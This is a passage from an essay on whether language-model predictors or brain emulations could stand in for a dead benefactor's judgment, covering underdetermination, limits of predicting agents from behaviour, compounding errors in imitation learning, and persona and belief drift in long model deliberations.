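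Even a clear success on ETHICS would not have solved the trustees' problem, because ETHICS measures agreement with common moral opinion and the trustees want agreement with one person. A better test would use people who can still answer questions. For each person, builders would train one predictor on past decisions and another on the same decisions plus brain recordings, then give both predictors and the person cases that force a choice the person has never had to make. If the predictor trained with recordings matched the person's answers more often, the recordings would have helped. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

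### From prediction to emulation

Emulation and prediction are better seen as the ends of a range, ordered by how much measured structure the builders put into the model. A predictor trained only on the benefactor's answers contains no measurements of her brain. Training it on her scans as well adds measurements of her brain's activity, but its internal layout is still not based on her brain. The network proposed in *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* would go further by copying the connections between brain regions. The model of fly vision described earlier went further still, since its builders took the wiring of individual neurons from a connectome. At the emulation end, the builders would measure every mechanism that matters and fit no parameters, which nobody has done even for a fly.

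*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) treats models like TRIBE v2 as complements to mechanistic ones, because they can predict a response without explaining how receptors and connections produce it. For example, researchers can use such a model to choose which experiments to run, but they would have more trouble using it to predict a drug's effect, because it doesn't include the receptors the drug acts on.

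A model's place in the range doesn't determine how far to trust it on new questions. The mouse model had no wiring built in and did well on new kinds of image, whereas the models of people playing *Super Mario Bros.* failed on new levels of the same game. These studies differed in species, recording method and type of network, so they can't show whether better recordings explain the mouse model's better results. They also don't show that recordings alone are enough to make a model reliable on unfamiliar input.

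Measured wiring can also inform a model's answers to questions the person never faced, because the connections between neurons exist whether or not she has considered a particular question. A recording covers only what the brain did at the time. If the benefactor never thought about a thousand copies of one mind while she was in the scanner, the network has to extrapolate from recordings of her thoughts about other things.

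## Why a model that fits the known answers can be wrong about the new ones

Extrapolation is risky because several rules can fit everything a person has decided and still give different answers in the next case. Suppose the founder spent her life choosing between programs for a fixed group of patients, and always chose the one that did them the most good overall. Her choices would fit a rule that ranks outcomes by total welfare, the sum of everyone's level of wellbeing, and also a rule that ranks them by average welfare. Total welfare is the average times the number of people, which is the same in both outcomes, so the outcome with the higher total also has the higher average, and both rules give the same answer for every choice she made.

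Now suppose the trustees must choose between a future with 10 people at level 8 and one with 20 people at level 5. The first rule favors the larger group, whose total is 100 rather than 80, while the second favors the smaller group, whose average is 8 rather than 5. Ten thousand more decisions about fixed groups would not show which rule the founder followed, because both rules would give the same answers. This problem is called underdetermination, which means that several models fit all the data but give different answers in new cases.

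Many more rules fit the founder's decisions. For example, a rule could add up the amounts by which people's levels exceed some threshold *c*, with each value of *c* giving a different rule. For a fixed group of *n* people, this subtracts *nc* from both outcomes, so the ranking is the same for every *c*. For the new choice, the smaller group scores 80 − 10*c* and the larger one 100 − 20*c*, so the rule favors the larger group only if *c* is below 2.

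A predictor would still give the trustees an answer. Bayes' rule shows where the answer would come from. Writing *T* for the total rule, *A* for the average rule and *D* for the founder's decisions:

P(*T* | *D*) / P(*A* | *D*) = [P(*T*) / P(*A*)] × [P(*D* | *T*) / P(*D* | *A*)]

If both rules give her decisions the same probability, the last factor is 1, and her decisions don't change the odds between the rules. A predictor's starting odds come mostly from what it learned about other people. Her papers could still provide indirect evidence. If she wrote that she wanted a house full of grandchildren, and people who write such things tend to favor totals, the odds should shift a little. But the trustees would then be relying on how other people's opinions correlate.

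### How many questions would be enough

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied how much an experimenter can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and seeing only its outputs. Each machine has a finite number of internal states, and each input can move it to a different state.

Moore showed that no finite experiment can identify a finite-state machine unless the experimenter knows a limit on its number of states. Suppose a machine approves the first 1,000 grant applications it receives. It might have a single state and approve everything, or it might have 1,001 states, use them to count the applications, and reject the 1,001st. If it approved the 1,001st as well, it could still be a machine with more states that rejects a later application.

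A limit on the number of states makes the problem solvable in principle. If two machines with *m* and *n* states ever behave differently, they will do so on some sequence of at most *m* + *n* − 1 inputs. For the two grant machines, this limit is 1 + 1,001 − 1 = 1,001, exactly the number of applications needed to tell them apart.

Finding the right sequence can take far longer. In a talk on testing machines, the computer scientist Mihalis Yannakakis gives the example of a combination lock, which he credits to Moore. If the lock has *n* states and *d* possible inputs, a tester may have to try all *d*ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. With seven states and ten buttons, that is a million, even though the tester knows how many states there are and roughly how they are arranged.

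People are much harder to test. If the founder's judgment depended on only 100 features of her mind, each either present or absent, she could be in about 10³⁰ different states. In stating the problem, Yannakakis also assumes that the machine can get from any state to any other, so a tester can always return it to an earlier state. The founder could not return to her state of mind before she read a book, so her trustees could no longer ask her what she would have said then.

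Testing can identify a person's judgment function only if we also assume something about what sort of function it is. We can reasonably assume that people don't behave like combination locks, so the founder would not have rejected her 1,001st application because of its number. But this doesn't help us choose between the two welfare rules, since both are simple and thoughtful people have defended both. Our assumptions have to be strong enough to exclude the plausible rivals as well as the silly ones.

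### A choice that turns on unseen cases

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine how much strong assumptions about an agent help predict its behaviour. They assume that the agent has an internal model of causes and effects, that it always makes the choice this model rates best, and that the model is right about what each choice leads to under familiar conditions.

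Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and there are five equally common kinds of patient. Working through their equations shows which treatments each kind of patient would respond to, according to two different models that the AI might have:

| Kind of patient | Usual blood pressure | What normally works | What works at level 1, first model | What works at level 1, second model |
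|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |

Under normal conditions, both models imply that A works for two fifths of patients and B for three fifths, so an AI with either model would choose B. Then a hospital gives every patient a second drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1. Under the first model, A now works for one fifth and B for four fifths, so an AI with that model still chooses B. Under the second, A works for four fifths and B for two fifths, so an AI with that model switches to A. An observer with perfect records of the AI's past choices and their results could not predict whether it would switch to A.

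The models disagree only about patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure had never been at level 1. Similarly, everything the founder had seen react to damage had a body and a life of its own, but the tissue in the laboratory's request reacts to damage and has neither. Her past decisions can't show whether she was responding to the reaction to damage, the body or the life.

Bellot and colleagues also give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a choice. Let *Y* = 1 mean that the treatment works, and let *z* be the level at which the new drug fixes blood pressure, *Z*. If the AI knows nothing else about the individual patient, an observer can rule out a choice *d*\* if and only if some other choice *d* satisfies:

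P(*Y* = 1 and *Z* = *z*, given *d*) > P(*Y* = 1 and *Z* = *z*, given *d*\*) + P(*Z* ≠ *z*, given *d*\*)

The left side is the worst case for *d*, where it fails for every patient whose response at *z* is unknown. The right side is the best case for *d*\*, where it works for all of those patients. The observer can rule out A only if B's worst case (2/5) exceeds A's best case (1/5 + 3/5 = 4/5), but it is 0.4 lower. The observer can rule out B only if A's worst case (1/5) exceeds B's best case (2/5 + 3/5 = 1), but it is 0.8 lower.

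The condition is easier to satisfy when the new situation was already common. Suppose that 90% of patients had blood pressure at level 1, and that B worked for 80% of all patients while their pressure was at that level, compared with 20% for A. Then 0.8 is greater than 0.2 + 0.1, so the observer could be sure the AI wouldn't choose A. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not how, no amount of past behavior would rule out any choice.

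People often violate the assumption that agents choose what they think best, as the effect of wording on philosophers' choices showed. Bellot and colleagues allow for agents who fail to notice small differences in value, by requiring the left side to exceed the right by some margin, and for agents whose beliefs about familiar conditions are slightly wrong. With one such allowance, the shortfalls in the medical example grow from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.55 and 0.88. So relaxing the assumptions makes behavior harder to predict, and a real person may violate them in less orderly ways.

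In another respect, the theorem understates how much can be inferred about the founder's judgment, because she left more than a list of choices. If she had explained in a letter that she refused to fund animal experiments because the animals were frightened, the letter would be evidence of how she would judge experiments on tissue that cannot feel fear. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing something about the structure of an agent's causal model can narrow the range of choices the agent might make. But people are often mistaken about why they made a choice, as the choice-blindness experiment showed.

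### Planets without gravity

Theorists built these rival models by hand, but ordinary training might tend to find the sensible ones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million sequences of planets' positions as they orbited suns, and trained a network to predict each planet's next position. In solar systems the network hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

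The team then trained the network further to output the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had been using something like this law should have learned the task easily, but this network's answers were poor. Software that searches for a formula matching a network's output found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The software found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

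Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks' preferred next moves were legal about 90% of the time. When the team trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. It had kept enough information about the board for its original task. A predictor trained on the founder's grants might learn enough about her to tell which applications would succeed, without learning what she valued in them.

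The design of a network can change what it learns. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues sorted coordinates into 7,000 bins. The network started with no information about which bins were adjacent and never formed an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could use.

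A network that could use only the planet's two most recent positions encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly in its internal activity. A network that could use 100 positions encoded the force less accurately, but encoded the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly. The first had learned something like Newton's account of planetary motion, and the second something like Kepler's earlier account, which described the ellipses without explaining them.

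The Keplerian network made more accurate predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Builders who chose between the two networks by their scores on familiar orbits would therefore have rejected the one that had learned about forces. But knowing the ellipse is little help if a passing star pulls the planet off course. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a model of the underlying mechanism can cope with radically new situations, though they present this as speculation and did not test it. They also knew what they were looking for, and that two recent positions are enough to predict the next one with Newton's laws, whereas nobody knows the equivalent facts about moral judgment.

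### When the best-scoring model is the wrong one

Builders with several candidate models of a person will usually keep the one that best predicts withheld answers. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often this picks the right model. They started with 20 image-recognition networks and about 4.5 million human judgments about which of three photographs was the odd one out. They fitted each network to the judgments by reweighting and combining its internal features.

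The researchers then used each fitted network in turn to simulate the participants' answers, with about as much randomness as real people's answers have, and fitted all 20 original networks to the simulated answers from scratch. The network that had produced the answers should have predicted them best, but with a few thousand answers it did so less than 20% of the time. With 100,000 answers it did so less than half the time, and with 4.2 million, still less than 80%. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the method works to some extent, but it needs far more decisions than anyone makes in a lifetime of giving grants.

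Much of the problem came from the fitting. The more freedom the networks had to adjust, the better they predicted people's answers and the harder they were to tell apart. With the most freedom, several very different networks predicted these answers about as well as possible, given how much people disagreed with each other, and none was significantly better than all the rest.

The exact percentages depend on which networks Avitan and Golan used. They point out that the problem is worse in real studies, because the true model (the workings of a human mind) isn't among the candidates. Picking the wrong network may do no harm if it will only be used on more photographs like those in the test. But the founder's trustees would be choosing a model by its score on familiar questions and then using it on an unfamiliar one.

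### While the person can still answer

Once builders know which rival models fit their data, they can look for questions on which those models disagree. If the founder had been alive, the builders would have learned more by asking her about the 10 people at level 8 and the 20 at level 5 than from another thousand decisions about fixed groups. Avitan and Golan similarly recommend that vision researchers choose images on which their models disagree.

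To follow this advice, the builders of a predictor for the living benefactor could train many predictors that fit her decisions about equally well, perhaps by starting from different language models or leaving out different papers. They could then search for imaginary applications on which the predictors disagree and ask her to decide those. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining predictors, 20 answers would be enough to pick one out of a million. In the combination-lock problem, by contrast, each failed attempt eliminates only one possibility.

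The builders would need more questions if her answers were inconsistent. If she gave her usual answer only 86% of the time, as some people did in the controversial kidney comparisons, each answer would carry about 0.42 bits of information rather than 1, and they would need at least 48 questions instead of 20. They would also need to vary the wording and order to check that she had a settled view. Even then, her answers could only help them choose among predictors that had already been built. If every predictor made the same mistake, they would all agree, and no question would stand out as worth asking her.

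Another approach is to keep the rival models and have the predictor ask the person whenever they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a program that does this. It starts with a large set of candidate models of the person and updates their probabilities as it sees more of her decisions. For each new decision, it takes the leading candidates and finds the lowest probability that any of them gives to each possible action. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and asks the person with whatever probability is left over:

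P(ask) = 1 − Σ min P(*a*)

The minimum is over the leading candidates and the sum is over the possible actions *a*. Suppose only two candidates remain, one for each welfare rule. On a choice about a fixed group, both give the better option a probability of 95%, so the minimums are 95% and 5%. These add up to 100%, so the program never asks the person. On the choice between 10 people and 20, one candidate gives the larger group 90% and the other gives it 10%. The minimums are 10% and 10%, which add up to 20%, so the program asks the person the remaining 80% of the time.

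Cohen and colleagues prove that the program consults the person less and less often as it learns. They also prove a limit on the harm it can do along the way. An outcome that would have been very unlikely if the person had made every decision remains unlikely when the program makes most of them. In a small simulation, the program recommended restaurants on behalf of a travel agent whose clients would leave if the recommendations were clearly wrong for them. It began with about half a million candidate models of the agent. Over 20 runs, it consulted her an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

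The proofs assume that the true model of the person is among the candidates. The simulation guaranteed this because the agent followed one of the half million candidate rules. For a real person, the candidates could in theory include every rule a computer can carry out, but no computer could consider them all. A practical version would have to use a much smaller set, and its leading candidates might all assign high probability to an answer the person would never give.

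The program also depends on having someone to consult. It would suit an assistant that handles the benefactor's routine grants during her lifetime and refers unusual ones to her. Her trustees could use the same assistant after her death, but she would no longer be there to decide the unusual ones.

### After the person has died

The founder's trustees could still have a predictor report when its candidate models disagree. They would lose the guarantees that Cohen and colleagues proved, but they would learn which questions not to leave to the predictor. They might also learn what evidence to look for. If the candidates disagree over totals and averages, for example, someone could search the founder's papers for any remark about whether it is good for there to be more people.

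The builders can use her old decisions in place of some of the answers she can no longer give. When they test several predictors on decisions withheld from training, they can concentrate on the decisions where the predictors disagree most. But if she never faced a choice where the total rule and the average rule favor different options, nothing in the archive will show which rule better matches her judgment.

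The trustees could also compare records built in different ways. Suppose a predictor built only from the founder's papers and an emulation built only from her brain each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The two would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68) and both be right 64% of the time (0.8² = 0.64), so an answer they agreed on would have about a 94% chance of being right (0.64 / 0.68).

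If both records tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is much weaker evidence, and in the worst case it leaves the chance that they're right at 80%. Two predictors built on language models trained on much the same text would probably share many errors, including a bias towards typical opinions. An emulation whose builders had tuned it on the founder's letters could share some of the predictor's errors too. The 80% itself would come from tests on familiar questions, so the trustees shouldn't rely on the 94% for strange ones. They can rely more on disagreement. If one record gives refusal a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%, at least one of them is badly wrong.

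The builders could test the predictor without the founder or a second record by adapting Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe. The probe trains a network on a few examples of a new task and checks how it extends them to other cases, which shows what patterns it tends to follow when it has little data. Suppose the founder's papers show that a patient's pain always mattered to her and a patient's nationality never did. The builders could train a copy of the predictor on a few patients with invented labels, such as "blue" for those in severe pain and "green" for the rest. They would choose examples in which the patients in severe pain are also the only foreign ones, then have the copy label a foreign patient who is not in pain. If it labelled that patient "blue", it would be sorting patients by nationality, which the founder ignored.

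In the Othello experiments, networks that did better on such probes also tended to do better on new tasks that depended on the state of the board. When the model predicts a person's judgments, the test is only as good as the builders' account of what mattered to her. The builders could check whether the model distinguishes between cases as she did in the past, but they would have no such account for a concept she never had.

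### The fitted parts of an emulation

An emulation's builders measure the founder's wiring, which rules out many models that would fit her words equally well. In the medical example, this would be like studying how each treatment acts in the body, which might let doctors work out what would happen to patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5 at a blood pressure those patients had never had.

The builders still have to fit whatever they can't measure, and Bayes' rule applies to synapses as it does to welfare rules. If two settings of a synapse give the same probability to every recording and diary entry the builders have, more data of the same kind won't change the odds between the settings. Some versions of the fly vision model preferred upward motion and others preferred downward motion. The two groups were almost in this position, because they did nearly equally well on the task they were trained on.

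It is hard to say how often such fitting would pick the wrong settings. Avitan and Golan warn that their results for human choices don't show how severe the problem is for brain recordings, which contain many continuous measurements at once instead of one choice per trial.

Builders who don't know which settings are right could make fifty versions of the founder's emulation, all consistent with the evidence, and put the laboratory's request to each. If 48 would refuse, the answer probably depends little on the settings that the builders had to guess. If 25 would refuse and 25 would agree, it depends heavily on something that the scan did not show. Even if nearly all the versions agree, they could be wrong because they all lack the same chemical pathway.

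Testers can also save an emulation's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another, which they could never do with the founder. Because no question affects the answer to the next, they could search very thoroughly for questions on which the fifty versions disagree. They would learn a great deal about the emulations, but they would need new evidence about the founder to find out which version was right.

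Some of that evidence may still exist. If the versions give different answers depending on the strength of one type of synapse, the builders could examine those synapses more closely in her preserved brain, perhaps with chemical labels that the original scan did not use. The trustees can't get more evidence from her diaries once they have read every page.

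## How errors grow over a long deliberation

Deciding whether the trust should spend its money now or invest it for the distant future might take a year of study, which the record would have to do in the founder's place. Each conclusion would become part of the history *h* that the record used for its next step.

Suppose that in the second week a model wrongly predicts that the founder would have cared little about people born long after her death. In the third week it chooses its reading based on that error, and by the summer it is working from notes she would never have written. The trustees asked only one question, but the model is now answering it from a history unlike any its builders tested it on. Tests of single answers would miss this problem because each test question starts from the founder's real history.

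### The arithmetic of small errors

If a record has a probability ε of going wrong at each step, and its errors are independent, the probability that it completes *T* steps without an error is (1 − ε)ᵀ. With an error rate of 1%, this is about 37% after 100 steps. An error rate of 0.1% gives the same 37% after 1,000 steps. A 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error requires a rate of about 0.01%.

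*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. A small gain in per-step accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error from 69 to 693.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that errors are never corrected. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a very easy task. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total of the numbers as words arrived one by one. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first word, but even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of making no errors over 15 words.

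The researchers then edited the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. Models made more mistakes at the hundredth turn when their earlier answers contained more of them. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason at length before answering did not. This is encouraging for predictors built on such reasoning models, though the result may not carry over to moral judgment, because a running total can be recomputed from scratch, which is usually impossible for a moral conclusion.

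Error rates might also fall as a task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed a constant error rate to explain why AI agents fail more often at longer tasks. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord now thinks the rate usually declines, but comparing tasks of different lengths can't show whether it does. Suppose the easier half of deliberations have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the harder half 5%. The average rate starts at 2.55%. After 100 steps, nearly all of the harder deliberations have gone wrong, and the average among those still on track is about 0.13%, even though neither group's rate has changed. To measure whether the rate falls within a deliberation, builders would have to run the same one many times.

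### When one wrong step leads to others

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. A program that has only seen an expert drive in the middle of the road may not know what to do near the edge, so a small slip can lead to a larger one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage when the program learns from a fixed set of demonstrations:

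*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + ε*T*²

*J* is the expected total cost over *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1. ε is the probability that the learner acts differently from the expert in situations the expert encounters. *T* is squared because a mistake can happen at any step and can raise the cost of every remaining step.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, every step could be wrong in the worst case. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder example by Kääriäinen, a chain of yes-or-no answers in which one mistake makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake cancels it. By Kääriäinen's formula, a 1% error rate over 100 steps leads to about 29 wrong answers on average, compared with one if someone corrected each mistake before the next step.

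The limit is lower if the expert can correct the learner on the learner's own path:

*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *u*ε*T*

Here ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into, and *u* is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the added cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If some mistakes cannot be corrected, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit is no better than before.

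Ross and colleagues reduce this second kind of error by letting the learner act, asking the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached, and retraining it on all the answers so far. Similarly, the living benefactor could let a predictor of her reflect for a week, then read its notes and mark each point where she would have concluded something else. The founder's papers are a fixed set of demonstrations, so her trustees have only the first guarantee.

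In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) improved that guarantee for learners trained, as language models are, to give high probability to whatever the expert did. They proved that the error from fixed demonstrations grows only in proportion to *T* if the learner uses one rule throughout, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the expert's exact rule is among those the learner can adopt. People are not that consistent, and for an inconsistent expert the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with *T*². Each demonstration is also a complete run from the first step to the last. The founder may have left thousands of decisions, but she probably thought about only a few questions for a year, and her diaries would not record every step.

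The requirement of an exact match also matters because a predictor of a real person will almost certainly fall short of it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that if no available model matches the target exactly, standard training can choose one much worse than the best available. On the paper's measure of the difference between two distributions, the ratio of the chosen model's error to the best model's can grow in proportion to the number of steps, so it could be roughly a thousand after 1,000 steps. Other training methods avoid this in principle, but they can require an impractical amount of computation.

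The results are worse for actions that vary continuously, such as turning a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially, even if the system being controlled settles on its own after a disturbance. An error that grew by 10% a step would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Errors can grow this way because a steady expert's demonstrations may fit two different systems, and a correction that stabilizes one can destabilize the other. More varied demonstrations can prevent this growth, and so can some more complex learners, such as those that commit to several actions at a time.

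This theorem doesn't apply directly to a predictor, because a predictor chooses among a limited set of words. An emulation's synapses do vary continuously, but its builders measure how the brain works instead of only watching what it does. Simchowitz and colleagues note that their result depends on the learner not knowing how the system responds to the learner's actions. An accurate emulation would contain much of that knowledge, though an inaccurate one might amplify its own errors.

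### Predictors that drift towards their defaults

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven language models kept up eight assigned fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models' answers gradually fitted the characters' knowledge and style less well, and their scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the characters' scores and towards those of the same models with no character assigned. The decline was generally larger when users gave the models tasks than when they asked about the character, and a predictor working out what the founder would do with her money would be doing a task.

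One possible cause of drift is that the instruction to play a character comes at the start and loses influence as more text follows it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work that found substantial drift within eight rounds and suggested this explanation. A predictor fine-tuned on the founder's papers would depend less on an opening instruction, so it might drift less.

In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic became less hostile over a conversation, and models told to be cold became warmer, as each returned to its usual manner. A model that predicts a blunt founder's judgments could likewise become kinder the longer it reflects, and the trustees might mistake this drift for moral growth.

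Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, compared simulated deliberations with a real one. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 59.3% before three days of discussion and 59.2% after. The researchers used six recent language models to simulate 498 survey respondents, chosen to resemble the panel. The simulated citizens read summaries of the arguments and then debated in groups of six. Their support for resuming moved by as much as 18 percentage points during the debates, and with all six models a majority ended up in favor of halting construction.

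Most of this movement occurred even without other people's arguments. When each simulated citizen could see only its own earlier remarks, final support was within 9 points of the figure after a debate. Jang and colleagues also presented simulated citizens with an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. When the argument was labeled as coming from their own earlier remarks, between 81% and 93% switched sides. Over a year of deliberation, a record's input will mostly be its own notes, so one mistaken note could have a large effect.

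These simulated citizens were much cruder than a predictor of the founder would be, since each was based on only five facts, such as age and occupation. Many individual changes of mind on the real panel could also have canceled out in its totals.

The founder would also have changed her mind during a long deliberation, so a change in the predictor's judgment is an error only if she would have responded to the arguments differently. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested language models that were not imitating a particular person. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. After reading political texts, GPT-5 had changed 13.5% of its positions on political questions and Claude 4 Sonnet 18.4%. If a predictor inherits this openness to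 argument from its language model, the trustees' choice of model could determine how easily the predictor's version of the founder changes her mind.

Some evidence points to more stability. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) tested models on moral dilemmas that became harder over five steps. The models favored and avoided the same values throughout, although the strength of their preferences changed. But five steps is a short deliberation, and a change in strength could reverse a close verdict.

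Drift also depends on the subject and the model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models stayed close to their usual assistant character in conversations about coding, but moved well away from it in philosophical conversations about AI and self-awareness. *ContextEcho* (2026), which tested 23 models in long programming sessions, found that some drifted almost at once and one hardly at all. Shortening the session history did not reliably undo the drift, but inserting a brief exchange to restore the assistant's character did counter it.

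Builders could use similar reminders to keep a predictor in character. In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that a regularly refreshed summary of a person helped most of the models they tested stay in character over 100 turns. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made simulated people more consistent by rewarding consistency during training, as judged by another language model.

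However, a reminder can also prevent changes that ought to happen. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, simulated citizens changed sides far less often after their starting position was restated in one line. If the trustees reminded a predictor every day that the founder opposed investing for the distant future, it would probably still oppose this after a year, even if she would have changed her mind by then. They would do better to remind it how she responded to arguments, for example by giving it her own accounts of times she changed her mind.

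### Two runs of the same person

An emulation doesn't need to be reminded who it is, but its judgments can still drift from the founder's. Some of this drift is harmless. The founder's own conclusion might have depended on what she happened to read first, so two runs of a faithful emulation could also reach different conclusions. An unexpected conclusion from one run is therefore not evidence of a fault, as long as the spread of conclusions over many runs matches the spread she would have produced.

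Systematic drift shifts the whole spread of outcomes in one direction. Suppose random events push an emulation's attitude to animals by one unit a day in either direction, and an error in the rules for changing its synapses adds a push of 0.05 units a day towards indifference. The random pushes partly cancel out, so their typical total grows with the square root of time, while the error's effect grows in proportion to time. After 100 days, the random pushes have typically moved the attitude by 10 units, and the error has moved it by 5. After 1,600 days, the random pushes have typically moved it by 40 units, and the error has moved it by 80. A fault that is hard to notice during a month of testing could therefore determine the outcome of a long deliberation.

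Missing bodily regulation could let such errors build up. A living person sleeps, eats and calms down, which tends to bring her mood back to normal. Let *e* be the distance between an emulation's mood and the founder's normal mood, *b* the amount that a fault adds each day, and *k* the share of yesterday's distance that remains today:

*e*(tomorrow) = *k* × *e*(today) + *b*

If *b* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.9, the distance never exceeds 1. If nothing returns the mood to normal, *k* is 1 and the distance reaches 36.5 after a year. If a bad mood makes itself worse and *k* is 1.01, the distance reaches about 368. A small fault that would be trivial in an emulation with a well-simulated body could therefore be ruinous in one without.

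Builders would need living volunteers to tell harmless divergence from drift. They could emulate 100 people, then give each person and two copies of that person's emulation the same question and the same library for a year. If an emulation is faithful, its two runs and the person's own deliberation are like three draws from one distribution, so the two runs should be the closest pair about a third of the time. If they are the closest pair for 80 of the 100 volunteers, the emulations are drifting away from the people they copy. This test would reveal drift even if its direction differed from person to person. It isn't yet possible for emulations, but researchers could try a shorter version with predictors now.

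### Whether reflection corrects its own errors

The calculation that assumes independent errors is too pessimistic if reflection repairs mistakes. Someone who miscalculates the return on an investment may find the error when she checks her figures, and someone who has read only one side of a debate may later read the other. Reflection would then keep *k* below 1 in the formula above and *u* small in the second bound of Ross and colleagues. Runs that had gone wrong in different ways could still reach the same view, and the trustees would not need a record that was right at every step.

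This works only if the founder's own reflection corrected errors. If her views depended heavily on what she read first, even a perfect copy's conclusions would vary with its reading order. The evidence is limited, but the repeated reversals that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found look more like wavering than correction.

The record must also copy her habits of correction, and they must still work after it makes a mistake. This is difficult for a predictor because its training data show her reasoning from conclusions she actually reached, and may contain little about how she would notice that she was reasoning from one she would never have drawn. An emulation has a better chance because it would include the mechanisms she used to notice contradictions.

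Finally, deliberation can correct an error only if the error does not affect the standards used for checking. If a record contains a false belief about interest rates, its other knowledge can expose the mistake. But if it gives too little weight to animal pain, every later check will use the same weight, and the conclusion will seem correct each time.

Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that errors have been corrected. In another experiment by Jang and colleagues, on Korean policy questions, groups of simulated citizens started all on one side, all on the other, or evenly divided. On six of seven questions, the groups ended close together wherever they had started, but on five of the seven, the real population's view lay outside the range in which they ended. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found a similar pattern in 20-turn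 debates between two copies of the same model. Across 20 topics, each model's responses ended up in a distinct region, and they did so again when the researchers removed the assigned sides or repeated some of the debates. Their measure reflects style as well as opinion, but the result suggests that discussions that develop differently can still reach a similar end determined by the language model.

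The trustees could test whether the record corrects its errors by planting one. Halfway through a deliberation, they could copy the record, add a false conclusion to one copy's notes, and let both copies continue. If the altered copy returned to the other copy's view, the record could recover from that kind of mistake. They should also plant errors of value, such as a note that animal pain matters little, which checking is least likely to expose. For a predictor, they should repeat the test with different underlying language models. If each model recovered but reached a different final view, the trustees would know that the view came at least partly from the model rather than the founder.

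## Does predicting every answer require reproducing the person's thinking?

Suppose builders made a predictor that did not drift during a year of study or have similar faults, so that it could answer any question from the trustees as the founder would after any amount of reflection. Two arguments, one from a computer scientist and one from a philosopher, suggest that it would have to reproduce at least part of her thinking.

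### Everything that could affect a choice

The computer scientist Aaronson uses Newcomb's paradox to approach this question in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*. A being that predicts people's choices shows you two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. The being put the million in the second box only if it predicted that you would leave the first. It has played this game thousands of times and has never predicted wrongly.

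Aaronson points out that you could decide by counting the letters in the name of your first-grade teacher. To predict your choice, the being would need that name, and nobody could say beforehand which other memories it might need. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can make a choice depend on any of her memories or traits.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which of them a given choice will depend on.
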